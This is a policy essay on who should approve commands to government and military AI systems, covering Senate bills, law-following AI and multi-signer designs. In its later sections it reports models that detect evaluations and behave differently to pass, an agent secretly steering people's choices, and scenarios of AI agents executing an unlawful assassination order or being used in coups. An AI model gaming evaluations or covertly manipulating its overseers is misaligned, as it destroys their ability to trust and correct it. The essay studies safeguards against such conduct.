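Several U.S. senators tried to put firmer rules into law. The most influential bill was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, introduced by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify an autonomous weapon or other military AI system before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding. For the second verification, the under secretary would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Both verifications would include a legal review coordinated with the department's general counsel.

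The under secretary would verify, among other things, that training and procedures make it possible for commanders to use the system in accordance with the law of war. The bill does not require anyone to state that a particular use is lawful or that the order for it is authentic, nor does it require a second person to approve a command.

Verifying a system in advance resembles the lawyers' review of prepared nuclear options, since both happen long before anyone knows the circumstances. A verification would remain valid for three years and would also cover "substantially similar" variants of the system. Peters's nuclear bill, by contrast, would require a certificate no more than seven days old.

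Congress would review systems instead of commands partly because the military makes so many decisions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. That was ten times as many as they could have processed before they had their AI-enabled targeting software. Giving each target an hour of legal review would require about 42 reviewers on duty at all times. The military could employ enough people to do this if it chose to.

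Coons and Reed's bill has other weaknesses. It tries to define the directive's phrase by sorting weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but the levels describe how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed, not what the human should do. The under secretary could also waive the updated legal review when the military needs a system for a real conflict or a "compelling national interest". The text allows the waiver to last "for longer than one year", though the drafters may have meant no longer than one year.

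The exemptions are also confusing. The bill expressly covers AI that uses personal data protected by the Privacy Act, but exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from review. An AI agent that searches personal records seems to be both covered and exempt.

Separate prohibitions apply even to exempt systems. The defense secretary could not use AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, or let an autonomous weapon use lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The secretary also could not use AI to monitor or track people in the United States without a warrant, except in activities conducted "in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

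If the director works for the Defense Department, the surveillance ban comes close to covering the protest command. The bill would forbid her search because it has no warrant or other legal basis. But if she invoked the exception by claiming that another statute allowed the search, the bill would not require anyone to check her claim before the system started.

### Bills that look at individual outputs

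Some of the other Senate bills deal more directly with individual decisions. Of the bills that Just Security compares, Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act comes closest to making operators judge lawfulness. It would require operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to assess whether a system's outputs comply with US and international law. Just Security notes that the bills do not specify how much time, information and independence operators need.

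Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review. That could catch an uncertain identification of a tank. It would be less useful against an unlawful command that the system carries out with high confidence, because the output may not look anomalous.

Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act mainly prohibits certain uses of military AI. It also calls for evidence that systems involved in the use of force make no more errors than trained human operators. This tests accuracy, so a system that always finds the person it is told to find would pass, even if the military may not lawfully attack that person.

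| Rule or bill | Who checks? | What do they check? | What does approval establish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senior Pentagon officials | Autonomous weapons, before development and fielding | People can exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force |
| Coons and Reed | Under secretary, after a legal review | Weapons and other AI systems, before prototyping and fielding | Commanders can use the system lawfully |
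| Schiff | Operator | A weapon system's outputs | The output complies with the law, in the operator's view |
| Gillibrand | An additional human reviewer | Uncertain or anomalous outputs | A person has reviewed the output |

Authenticity hardly appears in the table. The bills mostly address machines that malfunction and operators who trust them too much. Coons and Reed do require protection against tampering and "unauthorized parties", which would help against an intruder who steals the director's credentials but not against the director.

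### What has reached the defense bill

Congress usually passes rules like these through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, it largely follows Coons and Reed's text and adds substantial parts of a bill by Mark Kelly on human responsibility for weapons. Republicans on the committee accepted the language.

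The committee's version would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and to let people intervene or take manual control. Investigators could use those records to work out why a strike happened. The version keeps the ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon but leaves out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target one. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than some other Democratic proposals. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

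The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It tells the department to update its policy on autonomous and AI systems and to consider many of the same issues, but it sets fewer specific requirements. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version, which has the more detailed AI rules, the week before in protest at the war with Iran.

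In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the text the House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee. The same month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put "robust guardrails" into the final bill. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so none of the new approval rules is law. If the House's approach prevails, the department will write the rules for approving its own use of AI.

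Section 1061 of the previous year's defense act, as Lawfare explains, increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons and gave Congress some access to the department's legal analysis of them. Members can use that analysis to question a doubtful legal theory, but they don't sign commands, so they can't withhold approval from one.

### Dividing control to prevent a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a leader seize power without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation leaders have always needed. Among other measures, they recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

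Requiring several people to authorise a command is one way to apply the second recommendation. When machines do the work, a group of signers could restore some of the dependence on other people that hampered President Yoon in South Korea, but only if they checked more than whether the command was authentic.

Buying from several suppliers prevents one company's hidden flaw or loyalty from affecting the whole force. Under "any lawful use" terms, however, every supplier lets the same department judge what is lawful, so a leader who controls that department faces no more legal resistance from five suppliers than from one.

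## Can the AI system itself check lawfulness?

A missile crew can refuse to turn its keys, but once the missile receives two valid launch votes, it launches, whatever the reason for the order. A government can build an AI system that similarly carries out every correctly signed command, or one that reads each command and may refuse it, as a conscientious subordinate might.

### Two designs

In the first design, the system checks that enough of the named signers approved this exact text before it acts. Engineers can test this thoroughly, and no supplier's opinion about the law affects the result. But valid signatures show only that the right people approved the command. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in the protocols that AI agents use to identify themselves and connect to tools. These protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised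 to act, but not whether anyone validly granted it the legal authority.

In the second design, the system checks the signatures and then assesses what the command would do. If it received the agency director's order to trace protest organisers, it could search the court's register for the warrants before opening any phone records.

However, many copies of one model are a poor substitute for many people. At least one of ten commanders who decide independently is likely to refuse an unlawful order, but ten copies of the same model given the same command will tend to all refuse or all comply, so the chance of a refusal may be little higher than with one copy. A model that refused almost every unlawful command would be a much better safeguard than the commanders, but the leader could replace it with a different model.

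### The duty to refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the second design. A law-following AI is designed to refuse illegal actions even when its principal, the person it acts for, orders them. It must also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm the principal more than it helped, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

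In one scenario, set in 2032, a president tells an AI adviser to have a team of military AI agents assassinate her election opponent, and the agents do so. The order is authentic and travels through a channel built to keep the president in control during a crisis. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey it.

The proposal borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent must normally follow the principal's instructions, but only the lawful ones, and is personally liable for wrongs committed on instruction. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, agree that a principal's authority never supersedes the law, but note that software agents, unlike human agents, can't face fines or criminal penalties. Agency law therefore gives a machine no reason to fulfil the duty it sets out, so O'Keefe and his co-authors want developers to build that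 duty in.

Proponents of law-following AI worry most about government, where victims already find it hard to sue. Suppose a prison warden stops a prisoner's medicine as punishment and the prisoner loses his sight. He can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, even if the state itself is immune. But the statute allows suits only against a "person", so if an AI system running the prison did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI, and few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

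The law would treat such a system as a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. Many offences depend on intent, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have any. One way to avoid that question is to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that California's and New York's statutes on advanced AI already describe some dangerous conduct this way, as acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them.

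*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that anyone who wants to use an AI agent in a sensitive government role must first demonstrate that the agent follows the law.

### Which laws, and how sure?

O'Keefe and his co-authors don't expect a system to obey every law perfectly. They give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and care much less about jaywalking. They leave open exactly which laws to include and how certain a system must be that an action is illegal before it refuses.

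One possible approach is for the system to predict how a court would rule. American federal judges do something similar when they apply state law that the state's highest court has not settled. The system would have to ignore some ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon. Prediction also gives little guidance on the many rules that bind the executive branch but are unlikely to reach a court.

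How certain the system must be that a command is unlawful before refusing it should depend on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the command is unlawful, *U* the harm from carrying out an unlawful command and *L* the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm when *pU* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*L* + *U*). If wrongly freezing protesters' accounts is nine times as harmful as wrongly delaying a fraud inquiry, the system should refuse when *p* is above 10%. For a weapon defending troops under attack, the two harms might be equal, and the threshold would be 50%.

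A soldier who doubts that an order is lawful often takes less legal risk by obeying it than by refusing. An AI system can't be imprisoned, so its designers can set its threshold for refusing orders according to the harm to others.

An AI system that checks lawfulness would still raise false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 commands are unlawful, and that the system refuses 98% of the unlawful commands and 2% of the lawful ones. It would stop nearly all of the 10, but it would also refuse about 200 lawful commands, so roughly 95% of its refusals would be mistakes. The workshop participants discussed how an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to engage a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. For most government work, the system could pause and refer the command to a person, which would make a false alarm much less harmful. It might still need to refuse outright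 when a command is plainly unlawful.

### Whose reading of the law?

The president may issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and usually leaves this to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and his co-authors ask, without answering, whether Congress could require AI systems that would sometimes reject those interpretations. A system that must accept them gives no protection when the executive's lawyers are wrong, but allowing it to reject them lets a machine overrule the legal position of an elected government.

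As a compromise, the system could accept the government's interpretation unless the command is manifestly unlawful, much as soldiers do. Such a system would have refused to assassinate the candidate, but it would probably have carried out the first strikes on the alleged drug boats, because the Office of Legal Counsel had approved them.

Letting courts decide concentrates power in judges instead. If every government system followed the latest ruling, one district judge could change how all the systems behaved. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

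The developer also has to choose how the system reads statutes. Suppose a law allows warrantless searches "in an emergency", and the director declares a peaceful march to be one. A system that follows the wording might search, while one that considers the purpose of the exception might refuse. Lawyers call these approaches textualism and purposivism, and workshop participants asked which one a law-following system should use. Officials disagree about such questions too, but copies of an AI system would all adopt its developer's answer at once. Some participants also worried that giving the system legal duties would draw attention away from its developer.

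This weakens one of the main arguments for the proposal, that laws passed by elected legislatures are a more legitimate guide for AI than values chosen by a company. Hernandez Delgado (2025) goes further in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, arguing that a system that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit needs the moral and social judgement the proposal was meant to avoid. That seems too strong, because judges consider the purpose of a statute all the time and are still more constrained than someone free to do whatever seems right. Having the system follow the law narrows the developer's choices about values but doesn't remove them.

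Her technical criticism is harder to answer. She cites experiments in which capable models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass. A system could therefore look law-abiding when the government certifies it and behave differently afterwards. She recommends continued monitoring and tests designed to reveal the difference.

Even a sincere system with expert legal knowledge needs facts to judge whether a command is lawful. The lawfulness of the director's command, for example, depends on whether a judge signed the warrants. Legal ability is no longer the main obstacle, since OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025. If the system can consult the court's register, it may check the warrants better than a hurried official would. But its answer has the same weakness as Admiral Boyce's assurance about Iraq if it sees only what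 the director gives it, because she can attach a false warrant or describe the protesters as fraud suspects.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers already publish rules on illegal conduct. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec's February 2025 version, which O'Keefe and his co-authors quote, required models to comply with applicable laws and forbade them to take illegal actions directly. In its 2023 constitution for Claude, Anthropic used a softer, comparative rule, asking the model to choose the response least associated with planning or engaging in illegal activity.

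Both companies have since changed these documents. Anthropic issued a new constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October. The Model Spec is now based on faithfulness to human intent, and it treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The director's instructions would make her wishes very clear, so whether a model refused them would depend on those boundaries and on the document's other values, which include minimising harm.

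A company can change its model's rules without asking the government that uses the model, and a government can demand a version with fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in the dispute over "any lawful use". O'Keefe and his co-authors want the law to require AI systems to act lawfully, partly because they expect some customers to prefer systems that would break the law for them.

### What the tests measure

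Hernandez Delgado reports a test by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the law of war. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. A model would still comply with about 32 prompts at a 90% refusal rate and about six at 98%.

These are good results on the easiest kind of unlawful order. When a request openly seeks a war crime, the model can recognise the illegality from the words alone, as a soldier can with an order to take no prisoners. It doesn't have to look for a missing warrant or estimate civilian deaths. It may also refuse without making any legal judgement, because developers train models to turn down requests that sound harmful. A command worded to sound routine would be a harder test. Refusals can also fail under pressure, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will keep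 refusing a determined official.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) identifies a different problem. Its dataset contains requests for help evading rules that have lost their moral authority, for example because they are unjust. In one case, a volunteer who leaves water in the desert for refugees wants to evade a new law that treats this as aiding illegal entry. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking refused to help. A strict law-following system might well refuse too, so the refusal isn't necessarily a failure to follow the law. But a model that defers to any official-looking rule could also defer to an invalid one. President Yoon's martial law decree looked official, and a model that accepted it as valid might have helped to clear the National Assembly.

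*Blind Refusal* concerns people who want to break a rule, not officials who give orders. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) comes closer to ambiguous government action. Each of its 1,152 scenarios describes an action that would limit a right, and the scenarios vary in who acts, whom the action affects, how severe it is and whether there is a state of emergency. But the experiment measures whether a model endorses an action, and a model might disapprove of a command and still carry it out.

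A more direct test would give an AI agent pairs of identically worded commands, with a valid warrant for only one command in each pair. The agent could check the court register before deciding whether to proceed. Testers could count the unlawful commands it carried out and the lawful ones it refused. A model that reacted only to alarming words would do no better than chance.

### What the system can infer from a signature

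A system that assesses a command's content still has to decide how much weight to give the signatures. If the signers checked only authenticity, their approval should not make the system more confident that the command is lawful, because they would have approved an authentic command whether or not it was lawful. A command that seemed 10% likely to be unlawful before they signed should still seem 10% likely to be unlawful afterwards.

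Approval from people who checked lawfulness is evidence that a command is lawful. If they approve 95% of lawful commands but only 20% of unlawful ones, their approval reduces the chance that a command is unlawful from 10% to about 2%. An AI system that gave the same weight to signatures that only confirm authenticity would trust them far too much. The signers may also trust the system too much, because social loafing could make them check less if they expect it to catch anything illegal.

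If the system treats any valid set of signatures as proof that a command is lawful, it will not catch an unlawful command that the signers miss. The signers are then the last people who can judge whether the command is lawful, and if they are told to check only where it came from, nobody will judge its lawfulness at that stage.

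## How could the two checks be divided among signers of AI commands?

An agency that requires three of five signers to approve each AI command could divide the two checks in at least four ways. In design A, all five signers check only that the command is authentic. In design B, each of them also judges whether it is lawful. In design C, the five check authenticity, and a command needs approval from three of them and from a separate legal certifier. Design D is the same as C, except that every signer must also refuse a command that is manifestly unlawful, even if the certifier has approved it.

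Suppose the agency director sends her command to trace protest organisers and freeze their accounts without warrants, and the AI system carries out whatever the required people approve. Her chance of success depends on the design, how many approvals she needs, and how much the signers rely on one another.

### Counting approvals

If each of *n* signers approves a command with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* of them approve is

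*P* = Σ *C*(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*.

Here *C*(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* approvers from *n* signers. If each of five signers approves 20% of unlawful commands, exactly three approve an unlawful command 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.1% of the time, exactly four do so 0.6% of the time, and all five do so 0.03% of the time. A three-of-five rule therefore passes about 5.8% of unlawful commands.

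*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways for organisations to choose projects when the people judging them sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a "polyarchy" any one unit can accept it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, applies the formula above to committees, which can set *k* anywhere between those extremes. The next table applies the formula to five signers, assuming for illustration that each approves 95% of lawful commands and 20% of unlawful ones.

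| Approvals needed, out of five | Lawful commands approved | Unlawful commands approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.03% |

Sah and Stiglitz show that the best *k* depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one command in 100 is unlawful. Over 10,000 commands, requiring four approvals instead of three would stop about five more unlawful commands and block about 212 more lawful ones. The fourth approval is worthwhile only if approving an unlawful command does more than about 41 times as much harm as refusing a lawful one. A wrongly frozen bank account may not meet that test, but a wrongful air strike probably would.

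The calculation assumes that signers judge commands the same way whatever the threshold, and people may not. Piezunka and Schilke, in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, asked people to play venture capitalists and vote on nine start-ups. In one experiment with 351 participants, people voted for an average of 3.7 start-ups when a single yes was enough to invest, and 4.7 when three were needed. They attribute the difference to reassurance, because under a high threshold a person's yes decides the outcome only if several others have also said yes. Letting groups talk before voting weakened the effect.

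Investors may behave differently from officials with a legal duty, but the size of the effect matters. If requiring four approvals instead of three led each signer to approve 36% of unlawful commands rather than 20%, as many unlawful commands would pass as before.

### The four designs compared

The next table covers only authentic commands and keeps the three-of-five rule. The certifier has the same 95% and 20% rates as a signer who judges lawfulness. In design D, each signer is assumed to approve a manifestly unlawful command with probability 0.3, whether from carelessness or fear.

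| Design | Lawful commands approved | Unlawful commands that look routine | Manifestly unlawful commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B, if signers judge independently | 99.9% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| B, if all copy one legal memo | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| B, if signers lean on one another | at least 99.9% | 68% | 68% |
| C | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 95% | 20% | about 3% |

Nobody has measured these rates for officials who sign AI commands. The figures also assume that signers never mistake a genuine command for a forgery, that those in D never mistake a lawful command for a manifestly unlawful one, and that nobody is corrupt.

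Design A is good at stopping forgers. If each signer would independently accept a skilful forgery one time in ten, at least three of the five would accept it less than 1% of the time. But the director really did send the protest command, so it passes every time. A defender of the design could reply that it gives signers the check people do best, and that a court can deal with the director afterwards, using the signed record of her order. This is a fair reply when a court can undo the harm, for example by unfreezing an account, but not when officials have already learned who organised the protest.

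Design B does best in the table if the five judgements are separate. If the signers all copy a memo from the agency's lawyers, their votes contain no more information than the memo. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove more generally that as judges' errors approach perfect correlation, a fixed committee behaves like a single judge, whatever the value of *k*.

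Li and Hai also measured how much language models' errors overlap. Twenty-eight models cast 174,384 votes on tasks such as checking facts, computer code and solutions to maths problems. Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer barely helped, because the model usually repeated its mistakes. Even models from different developers tended to fail on the same cases. By Li and Hai's formula, a majority vote among an unlimited number of judges, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time if the judges' errors were as correlated as those in the middle 90% of the measurements between model families. Five officials may be less alike than language models, but they probably had the same training and are reading the same file.

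Signers who rely on one another to catch problems do worse than signers who copy a decent memo. If that reliance leads each of five signers to approve an unlawful command with probability 0.6, at least three will approve it 68% of the time. Five signers who each approve about 33% of unlawful commands are already no better than one certifier who approves 20%.

An agency could protect design B by giving the signers different lawyers and having them decide separately. It would then pay for five legal opinions on every command, and signers chosen for their operational knowledge might still be poor judges of law. B does resist capture, however. If the director controls one of the five signers, 18% of her unlawful commands pass, and if she controls two, 49% do.

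In design C, she needs to control only the certifier to get every unlawful command through. The agency's work could also halt if the certifier fell ill. A panel of three certifiers, any two of whom can approve, would ease both problems. If they judge independently at the same rates, the panel approves 99.3% of lawful commands and 10.4% of unlawful ones. C also takes less work than B, because it needs one legal judgement per command, or at most three. To avoid spending time on forgeries, the certifier can wait until the signers have checked authenticity, as the top level of a hierarchy does in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

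Design D improves on C only for commands that are plainly illegal. If the director writes that she has no warrants and wants to punish the protesters, there is a 16% chance that three of the five signers approve. The certifier then approves a fifth of the commands that pass the signers, so about 3% get through overall. If she instead sends a bland list of account numbers, the signers have no grounds to refuse, and 20% get through, as in C.

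The signers' extra duty in design D helps mainly when the certifier is captured. Every manifestly unlawful command then passes in design C, but only 16% pass in D. When the certifier is honest, the duty adds little, because a competent lawyer will usually catch anything that an ordinary person would. Signers could use the duty as an excuse to block policies they dislike, but it takes three refusals to block a command. If each signer wrongly refused 5% of lawful commands as manifestly unlawful, independently of the others, the group would block only about 0.1% of them.

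The larger danger is that signers see a lawyer's certificate and stop checking for themselves whether a command is lawful. If the certificate made each signer approve manifestly unlawful commands with probability 0.6, about 14% of these commands would pass instead of 3%. The signers should therefore decide first, without knowing the certifier's opinion.

### Choosing the certifier

Britain uses a version of design C for its most intrusive surveillance. According to the UK government, a minister or police chief cannot issue such a warrant until an independent judicial commissioner has approved it, an arrangement known as the "double lock". The commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) from IPCO, the office that supports them. Nine of the refusals were among 6,095 applications for targeted warrants to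 intercept communications or interfere with equipment, for example by hacking a phone.

This refusal rate, about 0.15%, is far below the 5% of lawful commands that the illustrative certifier refuses. The low rate may mean that agencies apply only when they have a good case, or that the commissioners are lenient. Nobody can tell which from the total, because the number of unlawful applications is unknown. A government could test its certifiers by adding deliberately flawed commands to their queue and counting how many they catch. The AI system would be set to ignore those commands. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests a similar measure for people who approve AI agents' proposals.

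The British system also shows how a government can weaken a certifier without dismissing anyone. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to let the head commissioner see certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the commissioner did not get them until September 2024. The home secretary, who issues many of the warrants that commissioners review, provided IPCO's 2025–26 budget of £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, although demand was rising. IPCO warned that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower decisions on requests for communications data.

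So the director should not appoint, pay, promote or dismiss the certifier, or control what the certifier may read. A judge is the best choice for commands aimed at people inside the country, because courts already issue search warrants and ministers cannot normally dismiss judges for refusing one. Judges know less about military operations abroad, so a more practical certifier for those is a government lawyer outside the commander's chain, with a fixed term and a budget set by the legislature. That lawyer would be harder to remove than the attorney general, whom Betts and Waxman chose for nuclear first strikes. A rule that the legislature must be told immediately when any certifier is dismissed, and why, would also discourage dismissals.

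Since qualified lawyers disagree, the director should not be able to choose among certifiers either. For each command, the agency could draw a certifier at random from a panel.

### What signers see and sign

Signers need to see the exact command, not just a summary, as the Bybit theft showed. The certifier also needs the warrants directly from the court's register, a list of everyone the command affects, and any earlier version that someone refused.

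If an AI system wrote the summary or recommended the command, both signers should also know that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour 86% of the time. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, so the agent may have changed fewer choices than that. Even so, a certifier who reads only the system's own account of a command does little to check it.

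A signer in design D could sign a statement such as "This text came from the director, unaltered, through the proper channel, and I see nothing in it that is plainly unlawful." The certifier's statement should be longer. It should identify the legal power for the command and who supplied the facts, give the warrant numbers, confirm that the warrants cover every account on the list, and set an expiry date. A certifier could not honestly complete it for the protest command, and a court could later compare the signed statement with the facts.

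A precise statement also limits what the AI system may do. *HDP* (2026) proposes a protocol for recording which person authorised an AI agent to do what. The record includes the person's stated intent, but separate software must check whether the agent's actions are consistent with it. This is easy if the instruction in the certificate is "freeze these 14 accounts until Friday" and very difficult if it is "disrupt the fraud network".

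A loosely worded command is also easier for the system to misunderstand. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how an enemy could feed a military AI agent false reports so that it misreads a genuine order. The signatures would be valid and the certifier might have judged the order correctly, but the system would do something nobody had approved.

In *HDP*'s first version, the people authorising an action must sign one after another. Later signers can see that their colleagues have already approved, which encourages them to rely on one another. A planned version would let several people sign at the same time.

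### Doubts and refusals

If certifiers can answer only yes or no, they have to guess in difficult cases. A third answer, "refer", would pause the command while someone finds the missing facts or a more senior judge considers the law. The British commissioners already do something like this. In 2024 they asked agencies for clarification in 93 cases, about seven times as often as they refused. They approved most of those applications after the agencies supplied more information or revised them.

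The system that Blycha and colleagues propose for controlling AI agents can allow an act, deny it or escalate it to a named person, who in their military examples is a commander. A commander can sensibly decide whether an attack fits the plan, but a doubt about whether the commander's own order is lawful has to go to someone outside the chain of command.

If a certifier refuses a command, the director must not be able to take it to another certifier. If each certifier independently approves 20% of unlawful commands, a second attempt raises the director's chance of getting one approved to 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and a third raises it to 49%. Appeals should therefore go to a fixed body that can read the first certifier's reasons. The director or a minister should also not be able to override a refusal with a written direction like those that British accounting officers receive, because a direction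 cannot substitute for a missing warrant.

Signers also need to be able to refuse without ruining their careers. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* analyses committees whose members face personal consequences for their own votes. Under majority rule, one member's vote often doesn't change the result, so members are tempted to leave the unpopular vote to a colleague. A signer who fears the director is tempted in the same way when three refusals are needed to block a command. The certifier isn't, because one refusal from the certifier is enough, but this also makes the certifier the obvious person to threaten.

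Signers who honestly refuse a command should therefore be protected even if they turn out to be wrong about the law, unlike soldiers under military law. To discourage signers from refusing whatever they dislike, an independent reviewer could read their written reasons afterwards and remove anyone who repeatedly presented policy objections as legal ones. The director should have no part in that decision. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends that whistleblowers in national security be free to speak to Congress, and that governments log their use of AI comprehensively. A signer who was outvoted could then report a command, and investigators could check the logs.

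### Emergencies

The double lock has an emergency exception. IPCO explains that in urgent cases, such as an immediate threat to life, a warrant can take effect before a commissioner has seen it. A commissioner must then be notified and may approve or quash the warrant.

The exception is useful for saving lives, but a director could abuse it. If she got a quarter of her unlawful commands treated as emergencies, with no certifier involved beforehand, the share that passed under design C would double from 20% to 40%. Genuine urgency seems to be rare in investigations. British law enforcement agencies authorised the use of 1,187 covert informants in 2024, and only seven of those authorisations were urgent.

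Three limits would prevent most abuse of the emergency exception. Someone other than the director should have to confirm the emergency, the signers should still make their own checks, and the command should expire within hours unless the certifier approves it. The exception should also define what counts as an emergency. These limits don't help once the system has done something irreversible, because a judge cannot undo a missile strike. When an irreversible act cannot wait, the certifier has to judge it in advance.

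Air defence is the clearest case, because nobody can convene five signers while a missile is approaching. A certifier can instead approve rules in advance for a set area, period and type of target, and the system can fire only within them. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha and colleagues, proposes loading such limits into a weapon before launch, so that its authority lapses outside them even if it loses contact with its commander. Advance approval works better for incoming missiles than for people, because a missile in flight is easy to recognise and shooting it down usually raises few legal questions.

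### Reversible acts and targets at home

An agency has to decide which commands its certifiers should see so that they aren't overwhelmed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting an AI agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse them. Fixed rules forbid the most dangerous actions and allow the safest, and a person decides the rest. In the director's agency, the system could automatically freeze an account named in a court order, refuse any search for people by their political activity, and send all other commands to the signers and certifier.

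The director could evade a rule like this by dividing one large command into hundreds of small ones, each too minor to go to a certifier. To prevent this, Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score between 0 and 1, and the system must stop and request fresh approval when the total reaches a limit. If freezing an account scored 0.1 and the limit were 5, the system would stop after 50 accounts. In Sahoo's hypothetical example, eight drones have a limit of 5 each but a combined limit of 25, so nobody can evade the limit by spreading the work across machines. The scores are matters of judgement, and the person giving the commands should not set them.

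For the most serious acts, the agency needs approvals that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, not just more approvals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this as a general principle, but adds that delay can also cause harm. For example, a judge who gets the warrants from the court's register adds more protection than a sixth signer who reads the director's summary.

AI commands against people at home should get the strictest checks, because a leader can use such commands against the voters, journalists and legislators who might otherwise remove that leader from office. Strict checks are also more practical at home than in war, because courts are open and fewer decisions must be made in seconds. The table shows one way to apply these points.

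| Command | Approval before the system acts | If there is no time for it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze an account that a court order names | Design A, with the order attached | A short freeze, then review by a judge |
| Shoot down incoming missiles | A certifier approves the firing rules in advance | The rules already apply |
| Carry out a planned strike abroad | Design D, with a lawyer from outside the commander's chain | Wait, unless the strike falls within rules for defending troops under attack |
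| Trace protest organisers and freeze their accounts | Design D, with a judge | Only to prevent an immediate threat to life, with review the same day |
| Use armed AI systems against people at home | Design D, with a judge and four of five signers | No exception |

At the rates used earlier, requiring four signers in the last row would reduce the share of manifestly unlawful commands that get through from about 3% to 0.6%. It would block few lawful commands, because signers in design D refuse only what is plainly illegal. The row's most debatable feature is that it has no exception for emergencies, since an armed drone might be the quickest way to stop a gunman. But police can still respond themselves, as they do now, and a leader planning a coup would declare an emergency to use the exception.

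The domestic rule also depends on who decides that a target is domestic. The director could describe the protest organisers as agents of a foreign power and ask for the looser procedure. So that her description does not settle the matter, the system should treat anyone inside the country as a domestic target, whatever their nationality or alleged backers, and do the same when it cannot determine where a person is.
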